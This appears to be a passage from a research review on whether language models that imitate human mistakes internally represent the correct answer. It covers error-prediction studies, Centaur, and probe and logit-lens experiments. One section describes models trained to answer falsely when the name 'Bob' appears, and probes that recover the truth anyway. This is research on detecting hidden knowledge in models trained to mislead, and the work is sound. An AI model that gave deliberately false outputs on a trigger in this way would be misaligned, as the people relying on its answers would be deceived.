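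An experiment by Zengaffinen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether having the solution matters. The share of the question writers' options that DeepSeek-V3.2 found rose by only four percentage points when it was given the correct answer, a relative improvement of 8% according to the abstract. The effect may be small because the model could already solve most of the problems.

Another of their tests suggests that most of the difficulty was in choosing the errors that people had made, since the models could carry out a given error fairly reliably. When told which error to make, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an answer consistent with that error 92% of the time. Only 62% of its answers matched an option that the question writers had linked to the error, because one description can lead to several wrong answers. They also examined 30 problems on which the models had done badly, and found that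 the models had generated about one plausible wrong answer per problem and then rejected it.

### Does more ability help?

If predicting errors depends on knowing the solution, models that solve more problems should predict more errors. Ross and Andreas gave models a pupil's misconception, asked them to pick the pupil's answer, and report both abilities for these models.

| Model | Problems solved | Pupils' answers predicted |
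|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

The two better solvers are also much better predictors. We would expect this under compute-then-distort, but a more capable model is also better at understanding and applying a description of a misconception. With only four models, we can't separate these explanations.

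Ikram and colleagues found the opposite pattern when models had to supply the missing final answer to a flawed solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the expected wrong answer 40.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Sonnet's figure to 51.8% but Opus's only to 25.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also matched or beat the six-times-larger gpt-oss-120b in most settings, and more reasoning made almost no difference to it.

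A difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. A misconception stated in the prompt is an explicit instruction about which error to make. To continue a half-finished solution, the model has to treat the error as characteristic of the writer and carry it through to the end, even though post-training has rewarded it for fixing such errors. A base model has had no such training, so it should correct the error only as often as the people who write such solutions do.

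### Models trained on people's errors

Training can remove much of this tendency to correct errors. The small Llama model that did best in the experiment by Ikram and colleagues was trained on only about 2,200 flawed solutions. It had already been post-trained before that, so post-training had not made errors permanently hard for it to produce.

Sonkar and colleagues wanted their models to reproduce a misconception where it applies and still solve at least 90% of other equations correctly. When trained only on errors, however, the models learned the misconceptions but became worse at the other equations and missed the 90% target.

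This behaviour is reasonable for a predictor trained only on one pupil's errors, since no example shows where the errors stop. Adding correct solutions fixed it, sometimes with only one correct example for every four errors. Ordinary training text mixes correct and incorrect work, so a base model should learn more easily where a misconception applies.

Ross and Andreas tried to improve the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions of pupils' answers without using any human errors. They gave the model questions with correct answers and had it generate wrong ones. It then inferred a misconception behind each wrong answer and used that misconception to answer the question again. Training gave more weight to examples where this reproduced the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. This modest improvement suggests that a model can't easily work out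 human errors from its own judgments of what is plausible. Because the procedure supplied the correct answers, it also doesn't show that a model can predict errors without them.

Records of real people's behaviour appear to help more. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to imitate each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They started with a post-trained Qwen model of only 4 billion parameters, trained it on records from many people in the same subject, and then trained a separate copy on each individual's records. A chess player contributed about 1,000 records at the second stage, but a mathematics student only about 150.

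These stages roughly correspond to shared errors and personal habits. The model learns what people in general get wrong from the combined records, then learns how one person differs from that individual's records. When the researchers replaced the combined chess records with repeated records from one player, performance fell.

| Task | GPT-5.4, prompted with the person's history | Trained model |
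|---|---|---|
| Predicting a chess player's move | 23% | 52% |
| Matching an English learner's pattern of errors (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Predicting a mathematics student's choice from four options | 61% | 64% |

The large difference in chess is partly due to the game itself. GPT-5.4 may be poor at reading chess positions, and people's moves are hard to predict without that skill. Maia2, a program trained on human games that accounts for a player's rating but not for the individual, predicted 45% of moves. Individual training therefore added about 6 percentage points over a model of typical players. In one position where three players chose three different moves, the individually trained models predicted all three, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone.

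In mathematics, the trained model's advantage is less than 3 points, measured on about 66 questions for each of 15 students. The figures also include questions that students got right, so they don't isolate the prediction of errors. Still, a small model with the right training predicted these students at least as well as a far more capable model that had only their history in its prompt.

The trained mathematics models could still reach correct answers. When Yang and colleagues showed them a student's wrong answer followed by a tutor's explanation, the models answered correctly 92% of the time. The researchers count this as a success because they want simulated students whom a tutor can teach. In the study of Raphael, learning from an explanation in this way counts as leakage. Neither score measures how often real pupils change their minds, since the mathematics records contain the correct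 answer but not what the student said after the explanation.

### Predicting people's choices

Many of these tests score a single answer produced at a temperature near 0. A good predictor of people should assign a probability to each thing they might do. Psychologists have large collections of human choices that are better suited to testing whether a model does this.

Suppose you can choose between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The expected value of the gamble is $50, so someone who maximises average winnings will take it, but many people prefer the certain $45. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers of language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human choices of this kind. The models' answers followed expected value more closely than people's choices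 did, whether the researchers asked the models to simulate a person or to predict what people would choose.

Asking for a prediction did not remove the bias towards the "correct" choice, which complicates the argument for third-person prediction. The paper also finds that models and people closely agree in what they infer about someone from that person's choices. People, too, tend to assume that others are rational. A model could have learned this assumption from what people write about one another, even though it leads to poor predictions of their behaviour.

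These were mostly post-trained assistants, whereas Centaur started from a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The training penalty was the log-loss on the participants' choices, so the task was next-token prediction restricted to human decisions, including mistaken ones.

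Centaur's average loss on people whose data it had not trained on was about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for the base model without the extra training. Models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments averaged 0.81. The base model thus predicted participants nearly as well as these specialised models. Its context included each participant's earlier choices, which would help it pick up personal habits.

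Critics dispute the larger claim that Centaur captures human cognition. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models in some tasks. Centaur may have relied on patterns in the earlier choices without using the instructions as a participant would. Using such patterns is a legitimate way for a next-token predictor to reduce its loss, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model follows the same mental steps as people.

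Another objection is that Centaur predicts only one choice at a time in its main test, always given the person's real earlier choices. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues reported in 2025 that when Centaur continued from its own choices instead, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. HACHIMI-II's tutoring test also supplied the real conversation before every turn, so its results may not carry over to simulating a learner for a whole lesson.

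Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found what looks like competence leakage in Centaur. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat up to 256. Transformers can easily copy long lists because the digits remain in their context. Training on human choices rewards imitating human limits only where those limits affect the training data, so the model's original abilities can reappear elsewhere. This kind of leakage doesn't require post-training as a helpful assistant. A base model could also show it when continuing the work of a kind of person who rarely appears in its training text.

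## Is the correct answer present inside a model that gives the wrong one?

A model that writes 26 for 52 − 38 may have computed 14 and then distorted it, or it may have emulated the error without ever computing 14. The output is the same in both cases, so behavioural tests, including those with simulated pupils, have difficulty telling them apart. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

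### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The recipe in *LUMOS* (2026) is typical. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs both versions through the model and records the activations at the last token. For each layer, it then fits a logistic regression,

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b),

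where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The layer whose probe does best on one set of questions provides the result for another set. Throughout this, the model itself stays unchanged.

Most of these studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

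A high probe score shows that the answer can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network computed it. The digits in 52 − 38 determine the answer, so any activations that preserve them contain 14 in principle, and a powerful enough classifier could do the subtraction itself. Researchers prefer simple probes because they can do little computation of their own, so a simple probe's success suggests that the network has already done most of the computation.

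Even then, the network may not use what the probe has found. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a probe could find the truth when the model's output was false. They assembled 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with a correct answer and an answer produced by a faulty rule. They then trained eight existing models further on each set to give the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty rule's answer when it contained "Bob".

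The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Bob's prompts separate the two, because a probe that had learned to detect the model's upcoming answer would follow Bob's faulty rule.

They measured success as

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

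The ceiling is the average AUROC of probes trained and tested on Alice's prompts, 0.89. The floor is the average AUROC, measured against the truth, of probes trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53. The best method appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn and fits a logistic regression to both sets of activations. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85.

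In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap.

| Question | Bob's faulty rule | Gap recovered | On harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Checks whether it lies east of Greenwich | 91% | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Looks for words from a list of positive words | 92% | 92% |
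| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for words such as "not" or "never" | 98% | 86% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Checks whether it appears in an accompanying text | 77% | 40% |
| Is this sum correct? | Adds one to the first digit of the true sum | 92% | 81% |

Bob's rule for sums starts from the true sum, so the model probably has to find that sum to make the error. The same is true of the four other arithmetic sets. The hemisphere rule, by contrast, needs only the city's longitude, which doesn't reveal whether the city is north of the equator. The high recovery on that question is therefore better evidence that a correct answer can be present in a model even when the model doesn't need it to produce the wrong one.

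The choice of layer also matters. Early layers contained little information that the probes could use. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead, perhaps because the last layers mainly prepare the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. They could choose this layer without using any of Bob's prompts.

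It remains uncertain whether the model uses the truth to produce Bob's answers. When the researchers reversed middle-layer activations along the directions their probes had found, Bob's answers changed relatively little. They caution that such changes may disrupt later layers unpredictably. One of their hypotheses, called "Chameleon", is that the model represents the truth in every context and adjusts its output to suit the character. That would be compute-then-distort, but their experiments don't test it directly.

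The finding doesn't depend on the transformer design. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on 11 of the tasks with Mamba, a recurrent network that compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions scored above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones.

However, all of these models had trained on large amounts of ordinary text before learning Bob's rules. They could probably do many of the tasks already, and the further training also rewarded correct answers for Alice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep its knowledge of the truth while learning an error, but not that learning an error from scratch creates such knowledge.

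The further training was also deliberately light, adjusting only a small number of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. The models also had only two characters to keep track of. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that a base model keeps every person's knowledge readable in most contexts.

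### When the examples in the prompt are wrong

A base model can also pick up an error from its prompt, with no further training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples from tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, for example with every positive sentence labelled "negative". The models then had to label a new sentence.

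GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 swapped examples than with correct ones. It had learned the systematic error, as a good next-token predictor should. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often as it did without examples.

The researchers then used the "logit lens" to look at how this answer developed through the layers. This method applies the model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer, so it needs no trained probe. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged at around layer 13 or 14 on almost every task, then rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones.

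| Model | Swapped labels, whole model | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing the late layers clearly improved GPT-J's accuracy, but the gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the margin of error. Even GPT-J's improved accuracy is well below what it achieved with correct labels, so saying that the early layers contain the right answer would overstate the result.

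Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in late layers attended to examples from the same category as the new sentence and copied their false labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 39% and barely affected accuracy when the labels were correct. This shows that these heads help produce the error, which a probe's reading can't show.

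This looks like compute-then-distort, since a prediction closer to the truth comes first and the error replaces it. But the task makes that order likely. To swap the label of a positive sentence, a predictor has to recognise that the sentence is positive, which is most of what labelling it correctly requires. The subtraction bug is different because a predictor can reproduce it without borrowing, so it doesn't need to work out the correct answer first.

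### Right answers behind wrong ones

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, using versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Nobody had asked the models to make errors. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.85 at the answer tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

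The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of question, including one where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the correct answer at least once. The probe could therefore identify the correct answer from the activations even when the model usually gave a wrong one.

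The probe could only choose from answers that the model had produced, so on these questions the correct answer already had some probability in the output. Likewise, if a model gives a myth 80% and the truth 20%, its output alone shows that the truth is available.

Orgad and colleagues also used probes to identify each type of error from the activations. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for cases where the model produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for cases where it repeated one wrong answer. Consistent errors therefore seem harder to detect from the activations than uncertainty. The questions were not chosen to test popular misconceptions, so the figures may differ for errors that people share.

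Their probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one task rarely outperformed the model's own output probabilities on a different kind of task. This suggests that the network has no single marker of truth that applies across tasks as different as trivia and arithmetic.

Telling whether an answer is correct is easier than naming the correct answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, attempted the harder task with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it three-digit additions and trained probes to read the first digit of the sum just before the model answered. In a set where half the model's answers were wrong, probes on the late layers could read both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy.

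Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already recover the digits of the two numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but they couldn't yet recover the sum. If a probe could add, it should have been able to compute the sum from those digits. But the researchers don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer. They think it more likely that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines better than the model's own output step does.

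*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with about 50 possible answers. On trials where the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

### How much of this knowledge is really hidden?

Later work suggests that much of what probes find is already visible in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half the conclusions were valid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

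However, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this preference alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the output probabilities by only 0.008.

The same study found that probes can succeed by using clues that have little to do with the reasoning. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.82, presumably because many false conclusions sound implausible on their own. When models of 4 billion parameters wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the activations reached only 0.82. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the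 text alone.

A probe may instead have learned which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to use one model's activations on a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. This often worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of questions. On the rest, a model's own activations gave a small advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

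Given these findings, a successful probe can't safely be treated as proof that the correct answer is present inside the model. A better test would compare the probe with the model's output probabilities and with a second model's activations. The objection about hard questions applies less to the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because a probe can't identify the correct digit from a sum's difficulty alone.

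### Separating the facts from a false belief

Stories often require a model to distinguish a fact from someone's mistaken belief about it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while Noor isn't looking. They used probes on Mistral 7B's attention heads to try to predict whether each statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it.

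Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. The researchers could read both at once from some heads.

The researchers then shifted the model's activations towards the pattern for a false statement that the character believes. The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The directions the probes had found therefore affected the model's answers.

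*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model may work out what a character believes. While reading, the model links each character with an object and its state. When asked a question, it looks back to retrieve the matching state. If the text says that one character can see another, the model uses a further lookback to add the second character's actions to the first character's beliefs.

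In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han studied the simplest version of the problem. They gave models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red. They then looked for the parts of the activations that control the answer.

They found two components, which they call a value slot and a router. The value slot determines which colour the model gives. It works almost equally well for questions about Anna's belief and questions about reality, so it doesn't mark a colour as true or false. The router acts when the model reaches the question, and selects whether the model reports the colour Anna believes or the real one. Adding the belief router to a question about the cup's real colour made the model switch from red to blue, and the reality router did the reverse. Removing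 the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%.

This experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But changing the value slot at that word affected answers about belief and reality alike, so the slot that controlled the colour didn't use this information to separate the two.

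In these stories, the model seems to select the false belief instead of deriving it from the truth, which fits emulation better than compute-then-distort. When the text described only what a character had seen, changing who the character saw changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer in 99% of cases, so the model was following the evidence available to the character.

But both colours appear in the text, so this is only weak evidence about errors that a model has to work out. For example, a page of a pupil's sums contains neither 14 nor 26 until the pupil writes one of them.

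### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would train some models from scratch only on the work of people who make a known error, and others on that work plus the work of people who answer correctly. They would then probe each model for the right answer while it predicts an erring author's wrong one.

The subtraction bug would suit this experiment, with three kinds of training text:

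| Training text | Does predicting it require borrowing? |
|---|---|
| Only pupils with the bug | No |
| Pupils with the bug, plus a teacher's corrections | Yes, in the corrections |
| Named pupils, some with the bug and some without | Yes, for those without it |

A probe could solve 52 − 38 by itself, so a harder problem such as 52,223 − 12,227 is a better choice. The correct answer is 39,996, but a pupil with the bug writes 40,004. Swapping the last digits gives 52,227 − 12,223, for which 40,004 is correct. The first digit of the correct answer therefore depends on the last column, but the pupil writes 4 first in both cases. A model trained only on answers with this bug doesn't need the last column to predict the first digit.

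The probe would predict, just before the model writes that first digit, whether the correct one is 3 or 4. The same probe should also be run on an untrained network, whose activations may preserve the digits without any useful computation. Another check is to probe for the answer given by a different faulty rule, one that nobody in the training text follows. If the probe predicts that answer just as easily, its success with the correct answer is little evidence that the model has computed it.

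Naming the pupils also affects where the correct answer can be found. If nothing identifies the writer, the model has to give the correct answer some probability, so it can be seen in the output probabilities without a probe. If a name clearly identifies a pupil with the bug, that probability should fall close to zero, and any remaining trace of the correct answer would be inside the model.

If the correct digit were readable only after training that included corrections or truthful pupils, the knowledge would come from that text rather than from learning the error. If the digit were readable in a model trained only on pupils with the bug, and the checks found no problems, this would be strong evidence that learning the error had given the model some knowledge of the truth. Researchers could also vary the proportion of truthful pupils, since a model with limited capacity may not learn to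 borrow if correct work is too rare.

For models that contain the correct digit, the next step would be to alter that digit in the activations and see whether the model's prediction of the pupil's wrong answer changes. It should change under compute-then-distort, whereas under emulation the model should still write 40,004.
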